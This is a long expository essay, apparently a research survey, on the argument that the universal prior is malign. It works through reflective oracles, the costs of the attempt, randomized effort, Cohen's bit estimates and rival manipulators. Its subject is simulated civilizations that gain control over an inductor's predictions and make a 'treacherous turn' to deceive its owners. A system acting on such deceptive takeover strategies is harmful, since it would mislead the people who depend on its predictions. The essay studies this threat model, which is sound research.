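A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. In Kusum's version, someone names a program that uses random bits, gives it some data, and asks whether the chance that it prints a 1 next is greater than some number p. The oracle answers yes if the chance is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

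Letting the oracle answer randomly prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own chance of printing a 1 is above one half, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if it is no. If the oracle always returns yes, the program never prints a 1, and if it always returns no, the program always prints a 1, so the answer is wrong either way. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to return yes half the time, which makes the chance exactly one half. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that every reflective oracle must treat such a program this way.

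Other programs leave the oracle with more consistent options, or with a single definite one:

| What the program does after asking about itself | Consistent chances that it prints a 1 |
|---|---|
| Prints a 0 for yes and a 1 for no | 1/2 |
| Prints a 1 for yes and a 0 for no | 0, 1/2 or 1 |
| Ignores the answer and prints a 1 | 1 |

Each number in the right-hand column is a *fixed point*, a forecast that remains correct after the program takes it into account. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) credits Fallenstein and colleagues with proving that reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects, and Leike and colleagues with proving that some are limit computable. Kusum describes an optimal predictor for programs with access to such an oracle. These programs can compute the predictor's forecasts to any desired accuracy, whereas the forecasts of the ordinary universal prior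 are only limit computable. Manipulators with an oracle could ask it about an inductor that uses the same oracle, without needing a simulation inside a simulation.

Reflective oracles don't help a civilization that has no access to one. Such an oracle is at best limit computable, so people in an ordinary computable universe can approximate its answers but can't tell how close they are, which is the same problem they had in predicting the inductor. Reflective oracles give Christiano's argument a consistent setting only if the inductor's prior covers universes that contain such oracles.

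Even with an oracle, the manipulators can't gain control just by copying the inductor's forecasts. A program that gives the same probabilities as the inductor never does better than it, so the program's posterior share stays at its initial weight, which is about one in a trillion for a 40-bit program. The manipulators have to predict the data better than the inductor does. They might do this by asking the oracle about the program for the inductor's universe, if they can identify that universe and locate the sensor in it.

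### A message or only noise?

One commenter argued that this arrangement could not carry a useful message. If a civilization can see its own future in the prior, it can do the opposite. The only consistent forecast is then a coin toss, and a message made of many such forecasts is random noise. If the civilization follows the forecast instead, many forecasts are consistent, and it can't choose which one the oracle gives. On this view, the oracle can be informative only about actions that don't depend on its answers, which excludes any message that manipulators compose by consulting it.

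nostalgebraist's critic replied that fixed points can carry a great deal of information. Suppose there are 2^100 possible actions and only two are fixed points. Knowing that the action must be one of those two supplies 99 of the 100 bits needed to identify it. In ordinary games, too, an equilibrium can narrow down what the players will do even though each player's choice depends on the other's. The commenter conceded the point about games. Both sides wanted a formal model of the manipulators' case, and neither had one.

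The time-traveller example doesn't describe the manipulators well, because they have no reason to contradict the forecast. If they learn from the oracle that a prediction of 1 will lead people to hand over a galaxy, and they want the galaxy whatever the oracle predicts they will do, they write a 1. They then behave like the program in the last row of the table. Even when the best policy involves chance, the message can be definite. Among the 1,024 copies described earlier, chance determined which ones wrote, but every copy that wrote produced the same sequence.

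Having several fixed points is a more serious problem when no civilization has enough weight to succeed alone. It may then be consistent for all of them to write, and also for none of them to. The oracle's answer would match one of these outcomes, but its definition doesn't favour the one the civilizations want.

### Which prediction should they want?

This matters for the motive because manipulators who can't forecast the inductor's decisions don't know which prediction to prefer. In the earlier photon example, the manipulators dealt with the unknown encoding by copying the inductor's past data, but they still didn't know whether to want the next prediction to be a 1. That depends on what people will do when they read a 1 and what happens afterwards.

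Suppose that the better prediction gains the manipulators 1,000 units, the worse one loses them 1,000, and the attempt uses up 1. If they pick the better prediction with probability *p*, they expect to gain

1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) = 1,000(2*p* − 1)

before subtracting the 1 unit. At *p* = 50% this is zero, and they should do nothing. At 51% it is 20 units, and they break even at 50.05%. With large enough stakes, a very slight ability to forecast is therefore sufficient. But they must have some reason to think they have that ability, and they will never see a result that confirms it.

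How much the manipulators need to forecast depends on what the inductor's owners ask. If the owners ask whether a policy will succeed, either answer might turn out well or badly for the manipulators over the following billion years. If the owners ask what program to run, a program that shares the manipulators' values can respond to events they failed to foresee, but the manipulators still have to predict whether anybody will run it. nostalgebraist's objection is therefore much stronger for the first kind of question than for Xu's example of choosing the next program.

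A commenter who largely accepted the objection thought a cruder kind of influence was still conceivable. A civilization could make its moral standards very clear, in case somebody who cares about the values of other civilizations simulates its universe. It would not have to forecast any particular decision. But a program whose inhabitants only display their values won't reproduce the data from anyone's camera, so they would have no control over an inductor that requires an exact match.

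## What would the attempt cost, and when would it pay?

Even when manipulators know which prediction they want, the attempt takes matter, energy and computing power that they could use at home. Christiano thought it could take extremely little, because manipulators who are far ahead of the intended model can cut most of their effort and keep most of their influence. His critics doubted both this conclusion and the reasoning behind it.

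### What the manipulators pay for

The manipulators first need to find a very short program for their own physics and list the events that a program might use as output. Most civilizations would study physics anyway, so only the extra work should be attributed to manipulation. Christiano agreed that the short program might be hard to find in some universes, but thought this would matter little even if it were true of 90% of them. Losing nine manipulators in ten reduces their combined weight by a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. Only many separate obstacles of this size would change the result, since even five would reduce the weight by nearly 17 bits.

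They also have to survey inductors elsewhere, including who builds them, which languages they use and what people decide with their help. The civilization in Christiano's story had already compared the intellectual histories of many others, so it would have part of this survey done. For each target, the manipulators must then work out exactly what data the inductor receives and how people will react to its predictions. If they do this by simulating the target's whole universe, they must also compute everything in it that has no bearing on the inductor, such as the irrelevant galaxies in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*.

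To write to a channel, the manipulators must also build machinery that controls an event precisely, power it, and keep it running for as long as they use the channel. Some simple channels are also very fast. A program can read a cell in the Game of Life at every tick, but no computer made of such cells could simulate the Earth quickly enough to supply a new bit each time. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* answers that the manipulators could finish the simulation first, store the results and broadcast them later. Even then, the laws of their universe might rule out a machine that can set the cell to any value at every tick, in which case they would have to use the simplest channel they can control.

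Depending on where a channel is, using it might also mean clearing an inhabited region or disturbing a place that people value. Xu expects manipulators to prefer channels that do little such damage, and thinks manipulators might need only very small regions of space. Suppose their universe has one usable channel of each length, starting at 40 bits, and each takes the same resources to use. The simplest channel then carries half of the total weight, and the three simplest carry seven eighths. If the number of channels instead doubles with each extra bit of length, the simplest ones no longer carry most of the weight, and more influence requires many more machines.

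*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* credits Abram Demski with noticing that a program may need many bits to point to a very late time. A project that lasts for billions of years could therefore lose weight in the prior as well as use up resources, though the loss is probably modest. If a program has to specify the step at which printing starts, making that step a thousand times later adds about ten bits at most, and a program that starts printing when a rare event occurs doesn't need to specify a step at all.

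A civilization that makes the attempt gives up whatever else it would have done with the resources. If its people already have everything they want at home, they lose almost nothing by using spare stars. If their wants are unlimited, every star they use for writing is one that could have supported happy lives. A civilization with unlimited wants has the strongest motive to seek influence in other universes, but it also gives up the most at home to do so.

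### Is the computation too expensive?

Predicting how people in other universes will use the prior may take so much computing power that the manipulators would rather use it for something else. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* calls this objection the "computational burden". A program's weight in the Solomonoff prior doesn't depend on how much computation it uses, as a commenter beneath *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* pointed out, but the program's inhabitants still have limited computing power at any one time.

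The objection goes back at least to 2018, when the forum user X4vier raised it in a post that abramdemski's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists as a variation on Christiano's argument. X4vier thought the manipulators would have to simulate all kinds of universes to find the ones they care about and the momentous decisions in them. They might also have to simulate their own universe to choose their channels. They would gain only a little influence over somebody's beliefs, because rivals would be pulling in other directions. X4vier thought they might do better to simulate happy copies of themselves.

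Christiano replied that the attempt would not take very many resources in total, because the manipulators can do the computation once and broadcast the result on many channels. He admitted that the question was complicated and that his original post had not argued the point. Xu adds that the resources needed stay about the same however much the manipulators write. There are many universes to influence, so the combined gains could justify the attempt.

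This reply works well for channels, since one copy of the data serves them all, but less well for targets. The manipulators can use one survey for all their targets, but they need separate data for each and have to divide their weight among them. Suppose the survey takes 1,000 units of resources, simulating each target takes another 1, and full control of a target is worth 3. If control were always complete, the manipulators would break even at 500 targets and gain 2 units from each additional one.

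The manipulators also have to divide their weight among their targets. Suppose they would outweigh the intended model by a million to one on a single target. If they spread their weight over 10,000 targets, they outweigh each intended model by 100 to 1 and finish about 18,700 units ahead. But if their lead on a single target is only a thousand to one, no number of targets makes the survey worthwhile. Even with the best choice, about 730 targets, they lose about 460 units. A large number of targets can therefore offset a fixed cost only if the manipulators have a large lead to divide.

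Some civilizations have much more computing power than others. Xu notes that inhabitants of a universe with abundant computing power might find it easy to predict people in simpler universes. Christiano suggested judging the difficulty by something like the largest 1% of universes in the prior. If some people in very large universes can simulate us and care enough to do so, it doesn't matter whether people in small ones can. Ignoring the other 99% puts the manipulators at a disadvantage of at most 6.6 bits, and a large universe can have a program as short as a small one's. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* still lists a large supply of accessible computing power among the things manipulators need. It adds that the inductor's universe has to be computable, and that the manipulators would need far more simulations to include it if it were not also simple.

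Christiano worried less about the search through possible universes than about data that an exact simulation of history predicts much better than an approximation does, but with much more computation. Suppose the manipulators save computation by using an approximation that gives each correct bit a probability of 99%, while the intended model predicts every bit with certainty. The manipulators then lose 0.0145 bits of weight with each bit of data. After about 28,000 bits, they have lost their entire 400-bit lead over the camera in Christiano's invented example. A video camera can record that much data in a fraction of a second.

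If exact simulation takes too much computation, the universal prior might be harmless once an inductor has conditioned it on real data. Christiano accepted this possibility, but he didn't think it would protect the kind of system he mainly had in mind, which only reasons about the prior and can't tell whether a simulation is historically exact any better than the manipulators can. The difficulty of exact simulation therefore matters most for an ideal inductor, because it checks every bit.

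The manipulators can also save resources on simulation. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes Wei Dai on a version of the argument in which they run a trillion reconstructions of the inductor's world and interfere at crucial moments. They can stop each reconstruction some time after the interference and reuse its resources for a new one, which starts from an untouched copy of the world's later history, so the number running at once doesn't have to grow. Manipulators who write on channels could save even more, because they can erase the simulation once they have extracted the data.

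A commenter on the same post asks whether a later civilization in the inductor's own universe could reuse the records of what people fed into it, and so get the data without a simulation. But that civilization's universe has the same laws as the intended model, so it gains nothing from simpler physics and can beat the intended model only if its channel is easier to find than the original sensor. The decision is also in its past, so causal reasoners there would see no point in trying to change it.

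The commenter also expected manipulators to choose easy targets. People who ask an inductor outright for the design of a safe superintelligence may not be very clever, and manipulators could easily foresee the right moment to mislead them. Taking over their world might therefore require far fewer resources. Manipulators also save weight by ignoring everyone who would be harder to deceive.

### Acting with a small probability

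In Christiano's account, the most important way for a civilization to save resources is to make the attempt unlikely. It could let a chance event decide, with a 1% chance of going ahead, and otherwise devote itself entirely to other things. Chance events turn out differently across the programs that contain this civilization, so it would go ahead in about 1% of them, by weight. Its expected use of resources on the attempt falls by 99%, and the combined weight of the programs in which it goes ahead falls by a factor of 100, or 6.6 bits.

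Cohen thought randomizing could not make a bad trade worthwhile. Someone unwilling to pay $100 for a pair of shoes could instead buy them with a probability of 1%. That would cut the expected price to $1, but it would cut the expected benefit by the same factor. He also could not see how tossing a coin to choose between two policies could produce more value than either policy alone.

Christiano replied that if the manipulators try less often, their weight falls in proportion, but their influence may hardly fall at all. If they outweigh the intended model by 1,000 to 1, they have 99.9% of the posterior. If they try half as often, the ratio is 500 to 1 and they have 99.8%. If they try only 1% as often, the ratio is 10 to 1 and they still have about 91%.

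Cohen's comparison does hold when the manipulators start far behind:

| Manipulators' weight against the intended model | Share at full effort | Share at half the effort | Share at 1% of the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 90.9% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 33.3% | 1.0% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.001% |

In the bottom row, cutting the effort to a hundredth also cuts the share to a hundredth. In the middle row, half the effort gives two thirds of the influence that full effort would, but 1% of the effort gives only a fiftieth. Manipulators who try rarely keep most of their influence only if their lead is much larger than they need. Christiano noted that trying rarely could also fail if other manipulators want to control the same prediction, or if some third program has much more weight than the intended model. In either case, the manipulators would face a stronger competitor.

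The reply also means that a defender of the intended model has to show more than that manipulation would use a lot of a civilization's resources. If the manipulators are 20 bits ahead, they could try with a probability of one in a million and still have about half of the posterior. To conclude that the intended model wins, the defender has to argue that the manipulators would refuse to act in even one world in a million.

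Tossing a coin to decide whether to act can make a policy more valuable here because the inductor's prediction depends on how likely the civilization is to act, whichever way the coin falls. Someone reasoning about the universal prior adds up the weight of all the programs in which the manipulators write, which is proportional to the probability that they write. The prediction is a ratio of weights, and as that probability increases, the ratio rises steeply at first and then levels off. In the shoe shop, the outcome depends only on how the coin fell. The difference between the two cases assumes that the inductor's beliefs respond to the manipulators' policy, which was also the condition in the earlier dispute about Newcomb's problem.

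Cohen also thought Christiano was treating a civilization that gives manipulation 1% of its concern as though it would, one time in a hundred, act as if it cared about nothing else. That would be a strange model of rational choice. Christiano answered that people who want influence will randomize only if they find no better strategy. If they understand their situation well, for instance, they will concentrate on the best channels instead of choosing among them at random. They might still decide at random whether to make the attempt, to spend fewer resources on it.

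A low probability creates a problem for whoever loses the toss. Suppose the attempt uses up everything a civilization has, and each version of it has a 1% chance of having to make the attempt. Before the toss, each version expects to give up 1% of its wealth. Afterwards, about one version in a hundred has to give up everything for a goal to which it alone contributes very little. As with the earlier commitments, functional reasoners would go through with it, and causal reasoners would back out unless something bound them in advance.

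Every version could avoid this by devoting 1% of its resources to the attempt. That works if weight grows in proportion to the resources used, or if the first few channels provide most of it, but not if the necessary equipment has a minimum size. A civilization that needs an accelerator as long as a galaxy gets nothing from building 1% of one, so it would have to decide at random whether to make the attempt.

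### How much effort is worthwhile?

A small model, with figures invented for illustration, shows when these savings are enough. Let *x* be the manipulators' effort, from 0 for no attempt to 1 for the greatest possible attempt. It can stand for the probability that they try or for the fraction of their resources that they use, as long as their weight grows in proportion to it. Let *w* be their weight at full effort, *h* the weight of the intended model, *V* the value of complete control over the prediction, and *c* the cost of full effort. Their share of the posterior is

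share = *wx* / (*wx* + *h*)

and their net gain, before any fixed cost, is

net gain = *V* × *wx* / (*wx* + *h*) − *cx*

A very small first effort *x* raises the share from zero to about *wx*/*h*. This is worth *Vwx*/*h* and costs *cx*, so the manipulators should begin only if

*Vw* > *ch*

Each further step adds less to the share but costs as much as the one before. The best effort is the point where the next step would gain exactly what it costs:

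*x* = (√(*Vwh*/*c*) − *h*) / *w*

If the formula gives a number above 1, they should make the full effort.

Measure value so that everything the civilization has at home is worth 1. Suppose full effort would use up all of it, so that *c* = 1, and complete control of the prediction is worth 1% of it, so that *V* = 0.01. Let *w* be 1,000 and *h* be 1. The manipulators could then take 99.9% of the posterior, but they would be foolish to do so:

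| Effort | Posterior share | Value won | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.0050 | 0.0010 | 0.0040 |
| 0.22% | 68% | 0.0068 | 0.0022 | 0.0047 |
| 1% | 91% | 0.0091 | 0.0100 | −0.0009 |
| 50% | 99.8% | 0.0100 | 0.5000 | −0.4900 |
| 100% | 99.9% | 0.0100 | 1.0000 | −0.9900 |

The optimal effort is about 0.22%. Raising it to 1% would bring a much larger share of the posterior, but not enough to justify the extra effort. If *w* were 50 instead of 1,000, the manipulators could still take 98% of the posterior at full effort, but they should not try at all, because *Vw* would be only 0.5, which is less than the *ch* of 1.

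The value of the prize matters as much as the lead, and weighting universes by simplicity could reduce that value drastically. In an earlier example, the target universes had a combined weight of 2^(−49) and the manipulators' home had a weight of 2^(−30), so controlling all the targets completely would be worth only 2^(−19) as much as home. With *c* and *h* still at 1, the manipulators would need a lead of more than 19 bits for even the smallest effort to be worthwhile.

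A fixed cost doesn't change the best level of effort, but it can make the whole attempt unprofitable. The most that the manipulators can afford to spend on research is their net gain at the best effort, which simplifies to

(√*V* − √(*ch*/*w*))²

With the figures in the table, the limit is 0.0047, just under half a percent of everything at home. If the research would take more than that, they should give up. Raising *w* to a million raises the limit to 0.0098, and no lead can raise it above *V*, which is 0.01 here.

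With the 400-bit lead from Christiano's camera example, the best effort would be less than one part in 10^60. Writing would use practically no resources and win practically everything, so the decision would depend almost entirely on the resources needed for research. X4vier's objection therefore still matters even if Christiano is right about the size of the lead, but it would apply to what the manipulators must learn before they write.

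Manipulators can reduce the expected cost of research in the same way, by tossing the coin before they begin. Suppose the research costs 0.005. Manipulators who always do it lose 0.0003 overall. If they do it only when the coin lands on "attempt", the cost of full effort rises from 1 to 1.005, and their best net gain is still about 0.0047. But to choose the right probability, they need a rough estimate of their lead, which they can't get without doing part of the research. A civilization that expects a lead of 400 bits and tries with a probability of 2^(−200) will have essentially no influence if its lead is actually ten bits. Uncertainty about the lead is therefore a reason to try with a higher probability than the formula gives for the most optimistic estimate.

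The result also depends on how the inductor's owners use its probabilities. The model assumes that the manipulators' gain is proportional to their share of the posterior, as when the owners sample a text from the inductor's probabilities. If the owners always follow the more likely prediction, the manipulators need only slightly more than half of the posterior. An effort just above 0.1% then secures the whole prize, for a net gain of almost 0.009. But if the owners act only on 99% confidence or more, the manipulators need an effort of 9.9%, nearly ten times what the prize is worth. Cautious owners can therefore deter manipulators with a modest lead, but manipulators with a lead of hundreds of bits would need almost no extra effort to reach 99%.

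### Making the prior harder to predict

People who use an inductor could also try to make manipulation require more computation. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests using very precise historical data to choose which version of the universal prior to use. For example, they might record a thermometer's exact readings for a year and use the last digits to choose among a million programming languages. To predict the choice, manipulators would have to simulate that year in exact detail.

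If they don't have the resources for this, they also lose the part of the anthropic update that comes from knowing which inductors use a language that favours their universe. They have to spread their effort over all the inductors that might end up with such a language. Xu's earlier guess about how rare these languages are implies that this divides *w* by a million to a billion, a loss of 20 to 30 bits. He hopes every civilization would then lose interest in the decision.

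If *w* starts at a billion in the model, the manipulators' best net gain is 0.00999, almost the whole prize. If randomizing the language divides *w* by a million, they are in the position shown in the table, where their best net gain is less than half of the prize, leaving less for research. If it divides *w* by a billion, *w* is 1 and they should not try. Either reduction would barely change the net gain of manipulators with a lead of 400 bits.

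The extra research may also take less work than it seems. To match the inductor's data bit for bit, the manipulators may already need an exact simulation of its world. If that simulation includes the thermometer, they learn the language without further work. The owners would do better to use events that leave no trace in the inductor's data, because a simulation designed to save computation might omit them. Truly random events would be better still, since simulation cannot determine how they turn out.

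This protection has a drawback. If the language the owners draw describes their own world awkwardly, the intended model will be longer, and the inductor may make more mistakes before it settles on the real source of the data.

Xu's proposal assumes that precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true for people in universes with enormous computing power. It also assumes that manipulators in different universes can't coordinate. If each of the million languages favours a different civilization, those civilizations could all copy the same data and agree to aim for the same result. Each would still have to spread its effort over inductors that might draw any of the languages, but no civilization would mind which language the owners drew, because it would always favour one that was aiming for the agreed result.

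## How rare can the motive be before the argument fails?

A civilization that could profit from influencing an inductor may still not want to, because its values are local, easily satisfied or opposed to deception. Suppose that only a fraction *f* of civilizations try. The rest write nothing useful on their channels, so the manipulators keep only a fraction *f* of the weight they would have if everyone tried. In bits, they lose

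log₂(1/*f*)

The loss is about 10 bits if one civilization in a thousand tries, about 20 if one in a million does, and about 30 if one in a billion does.

This fraction, *f*, counts each civilization in proportion to the weight of its program. Suppose one civilization's universe and channel take 40 bits to specify, and those of a thousand others take 60 bits each. Together the thousand weigh about a thousandth as much as the one. If all the thousand try to influence the inductor and the simple one does not, *f* is about one in a thousand and the manipulators lose ten bits, even though nearly every civilization tries. If only the simple one tries, the manipulators lose almost nothing.

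Christiano argued in his original post that *f* is unlikely to be tiny. Nobody can predict exactly what a civilization will do, but we can study our own from the inside. If ours has a plausible motive for doing something, he thought it fair to give that a non-negligible probability. A strategy with a probability of one in a thousand adds only ten bits, and he expected the real probability to be considerably higher.

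Cohen agreed that ten bits is small compared with the full description of a world like ours, but warned against treating it as negligible, since the outcome depends only on the difference in length between competing programs. In the invented camera example, the manipulators led the intended model by ten bits, so a motive found in one civilization in a thousand would leave the two about level. With the 400-bit lead from Christiano's example, the manipulators would still be far ahead even if only one civilization in 10^100 tried.

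Cohen also objected to how such losses accumulate. Christiano allowed a few bits for a lucky guess about the channel and a few more for the decision to try. Cohen thought each step replaced what a sensible civilization would do with something it would do only rarely. "I'm not just haggling over bits," he wrote. In his view, the civilization's pursuit of its goals ended up explaining little or nothing of what it did.

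### Cohen's estimates

Cohen eventually put a figure on each step. He compared the manipulators with the program that selects important predictions directly, without a civilization. Singling out one camera's data from the other important data takes the same number of bits in both cases, so he left that step out.

| What the program has to include | Point estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
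| Civilizations emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun to print | 18 | 10–30 |
| They make good guesses about a channel they can control | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to print data resembling important predictions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide on a treacherous turn | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total for manipulators** | **96, later 81** | |
| **Direct selection of important predictions** | **30** | **18–100** |

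These are guesses, and Cohen presented them as such. Each range is his 50% interval for the estimate he would reach after an hour of thinking and writing alone. The figures leave out whatever it takes to get past trivial programs, such as one that prints zeros forever, because that applies equally to both sides.

On Cohen's numbers, the argument fails even if every civilization is eager to manipulate. The original point estimates put the manipulators 66 bits behind, or odds of about 70 billion billion to one against them. The last two steps, which make up the motive, account for 20 of those bits, equivalent to one willing civilization in a million. Without those 20 bits, the manipulators would still be 46 bits behind. With the later figure for the channel, removing them would reduce the deficit from 51 bits to 31.

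Reducing the share of civilizations that try to manipulate from all of them to one in a million would change the winner only if the direct program took between 76 and 96 bits, or between 61 and 81 with the later figure. A shorter direct program wins even when every civilization tries, and a longer one loses even when only one in a million does. Both intervals lie inside Cohen's range for the direct program, though well above his point estimate.

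The ranges are so wide that either the manipulators or the direct program could come out ahead. The manipulators' total is 47 bits at the low ends of their ranges and 277 at the high ends. Cohen thought the ranges were fairly correlated, so the low figures probably occur together. With every figure in the table at its low end, the manipulators are 29 bits behind, and the motive accounts for nine of those bits. With every figure at its high end, they are 177 bits behind, and the motive accounts for 47. But if the manipulators' figures are low and the direct program's is high, the manipulators are 53 bits ahead.

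### Christiano's reply

Christiano read the last two steps as a claim that one civilization in a million would try to influence the prior. He found this "surprisingly low but not totally indefensible", and thought it depended on how many resources the attempt would take. He didn't see why Cohen had separated the decision to copy data from the decision to mislead, since a civilization that wanted to influence predictors would do both. Cohen had separated them because he estimated that 31 in 32 of the civilizations that copy data do so only to keep their simulation running.

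If so many civilizations predict honestly, a large lead over the intended model isn't enough to give the manipulators control. The honest civilizations share that lead because they live in equally simple universes and write the same data on the same channels. At the important decision, the honest civilizations have about 97% of the posterior and the manipulators about 3%. That 3% could still justify trying to gain a galaxy. The five bits would shrink if, as Christiano believed, people who fear for their simulation are making a mistake most advanced civilizations would avoid.

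Christiano mainly disagreed with the first three rows. Cohen's direct program can search many universes for what it needs, while the manipulators in the table must arise in one universe and guess how that universe's program prints. Christiano thought the fair comparison was with another searching program, which would scan many universes for some pattern that a civilization could produce in order to be read, and print what it found. For example, it might look for the most common sequence or the highest-energy experiments. He thought such a pattern was extremely likely to be easier to specify than an important prediction.

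This kind of search could also make the rarity of the motive almost irrelevant. Suppose one civilization in a million builds a beacon, a structure meant for a program to find. A program that reads from one universe chosen blindly has a one-in-a-million chance of reading a beacon. If the program instead searches until it finds one, it passes over the civilizations that didn't build beacons, and the code that recognizes a beacon is the same length however rare beacons are. This advantage depends on the beacon using a pattern that seldom arises naturally. If nature produces the pattern a thousand times as often as civilizations do, the search mostly finds natural examples, and the manipulators lose about ten bits.

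Cohen accepted that searching would save a significant number of bits over his first three rows. But he said the program would need to find patterns that seem deliberate, since a pattern that somebody merely could have made carries no message. It would also need rules for combining several beacons or choosing between them, and for turning a physical structure into bits. His very preliminary guess was that programs that search for messages and programs that search for important data would differ in length by no more than 8 to 15 bits.

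With a difference this small, the motive could decide the outcome. Suppose the search for messages is ten bits shorter than the direct program. If the search skips the unwilling civilizations completely, the manipulators outweigh the direct program by about a thousand to one. If specifying the motive adds the full 20 bits, the direct program outweighs the manipulators by the same ratio.

The two also disagreed about the 30 bits for the direct program, which has to define the universal prior and so needs a way of running other programs. Christiano argued that even a simple interpreter, a program that runs other programs written in its own language, is far more complicated than the simplest universes one can write in that language. Cohen replied that civilizations face the same difficulty, because advanced life can exist only in universes that support general computation. He therefore expected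 universes that organize themselves into simple computations to be at least as common as those that organize themselves into life, though he accepted that others could reasonably have different intuitions.

Christiano's original post gives only a rough total. He thought it plausible that, among programs that do anything interesting, civilizations trying to copy important data have more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight, which corresponds to less than 20 or 30 bits. That is 66 to 76 bits below Cohen's first total. A rare motive would be hard to fit within Christiano's total, since a motive found in one civilization in a million would use up all 20 bits before the program had described a universe. Cohen thought the figure might be right for civilizations in general, but not for those that had successfully controlled their output. Neither man derived his figures from a count of actual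 programs, so the gap reflects a difference in judgment.

### Is one willing civilization enough?

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu calls the argument "closer to an existence claim than a for-all claim". He thinks at least one simple universe probably contains a civilization that wants to influence ours, even if most civilizations are too complicated or uninterested. That universe only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict the data equally well, not in absolute terms.

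The camera example shows how demanding that condition is. The intended model takes 510 bits, and the manipulators need 460 to single out the camera's data, even after the anthropic update. A willing civilization can outweigh the intended model only if its universe and channel take fewer than 50 bits. Infinitely many programs are longer than 50 bits, and some surely contain civilizations eager to manipulate us, but a civilization whose universe and channel take 80 bits has only about a billionth of the intended model's weight.

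The chance that a willing civilization exists below the 50-bit limit depends on how many candidate universes there are. Suppose there is one usable universe at each length from 40 bits upwards, and each has one chance in a thousand of containing a willing civilization. Only ten of these universes are below the limit, so the chance that at least one contains a willing civilization is about 1%. If the number of universes instead doubles with each extra bit, 1,023 are below the limit, and the chance rises to about 64%. Even then, the simplest willing civilization would probably have an advantage of only a bit or two over the intended model.

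The number of universes matters less if versions of a civilization with the same laws of physics make different choices. If a thousandth of the versions in the 40-bit universe try, the loss is ten bits and no other universe has to contribute. But some reasons for refusing may apply to every version. For instance, if the physics of that universe favours minds that care only about their own surroundings, all its civilizations could refuse.

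A reviewer of Xu's post complained that its verbal arguments make it hard to compare two quantities. One is the number of universes full of civilizations among programs below some length, and the other is the number of people making decisions with the universal prior among programs below another length. Finding one willing civilization answers only part of this, because it has to divide its effort among all the decisions it wants to influence. The reviewer found no attempt at either count in the post's replies to objections, and asked for at least some numerical estimates.

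On the figures Xu does give, the argument would survive almost any degree of reluctance. He allows at most a thousand bytes for a universe with life and a million for an important decision, a difference of nearly a million bytes. He suggests using these to specify further properties of the universe that make its inhabitants more likely to want to influence that particular decision. A million bytes is eight million bits, so the motive could be rarer than one in 2^7,000,000 and the manipulators would still have more weight in the prior.

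This margin exists only against programs that need the full million bytes to describe the data. Cohen's direct program makes the same saving as the manipulators, so one willing civilization may not outweigh it, however simple that civilization's universe is. On Cohen's later figures, the direct program has a weight of 2^(−30), while all the civilizations that guess their channel correctly before it opens have a combined weight of 2^(−61). No single civilization can weigh more than all of them together, so on those figures the existence claim fails even if every civilization has the motive.

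## What happens when many civilizations want to influence the same inductor?

The estimates so far are sums over all the willing civilizations, which assumes they want the same prediction. But one civilization might want the people who consult an inductor to fill their galaxy with happy lives, while another wants monuments there and a third wants nobody to settle it. Each then has to compete with the others as well as with the intended model.

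### Would opposed manipulators cancel out?

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes the objection that competition makes trying to influence an inductor pointless. If many civilizations try to influence a decision, they are unlikely to share preferences, and on average as many should push one way as the other. Each of them can work this out, so each expects to have almost no influence and doesn't spend resources on trying. If a few try anyway, their efforts should also cancel out.

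X4vier objected that competition would leave each manipulator with very little influence. Christiano replied that this doesn't show that the universal prior is safe. A civilization gains a great deal by manipulating the prior if nobody else does. If so many manipulate it that each gains little, together they already control the prior, which is what X4vier wanted to deny. Christiano agreed that falling returns would limit manipulation, but thought they would do so only after manipulators held a large majority of the probability.

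Opposing efforts still matter when they balance, which the objection also overlooks. Suppose civilizations A and B each outweigh the intended model by 1,000 to 1. A wants the inductor to predict a 1, while B wants a 0, which is also what the intended model prints. The inductor gives each bit a probability of about 50%. If A gave up, the probability of a 1 would fall to zero, so A's effort is worth half the prize to A. With fifty equally strong civilizations on each side, if one withdrew, the probability of its preferred bit would still fall from 50% to about 49.5%. If the prize is a galaxy like ours, that half a percent is something like a billion stars.

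The balance doesn't help the inductor's owners either. Without A and B, the inductor would be certain of a 0, but now it is almost completely unsure. If the owners ask for a long text, the two most probable answers can both be false. In the sealed room example, A and B might each write a program that serves their own ends. The inductor would then give each program a probability of just under 50%, and give the text that the person in the room would really write about 0.05%.

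Long texts also rarely have opposites, so civilizations that want different texts usually dilute each other's influence without cancelling it. If a hundred civilizations want a hundred different programs, each gets about 1% of the posterior, and no program undoes another.

Even on a yes-or-no question, influences that balance on average may not balance in a particular case. If 100 equally strong civilizations each pick a side at random, a split of 55 to 45 is ordinary. Their preferences may also not be random. In a comment quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wei Dai argues that people who suspect that many different simulators may alter their world would have a strong reason to study how these changes are distributed instead of assuming that they cancel.

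### How often would strong rivals meet?

Part of Xu's answer to the cancelling argument is that weight falls steeply with program length. For any given version of the prior, one simple universe might therefore have most of the influence. If the simplest universe with willing inhabitants takes 40 bits to specify and the next takes 50, the first has about a thousand times the weight of the second.

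Differences between the programming languages that inductors use could also reduce competition. Suppose A's universe takes 40 bits to specify in one language and 60 in another, and B's takes the reverse. Each then has about a million times the other's weight in inductors that use the language favoring it. The anthropic update already gives each a reason to concentrate on those inductors, so they would seldom compete seriously for the same one.

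Xu also expects civilizations with different values to care about different decisions. Say there are 100 equally simple civilizations, and each cares about one decision in a thousand, chosen independently of the others. A civilization that cares about a particular decision then has about a 91% chance of being the only one that does.

This second answer is weakest for the most valuable decisions, which give manipulators the strongest motive and are therefore the most likely to attract many of them. A civilization that values happy lives and one that values monuments may ignore each other's preferred questions about medicine or architecture, but both want to choose the program that will control a galaxy, because a galaxy's resources help with almost any goal.

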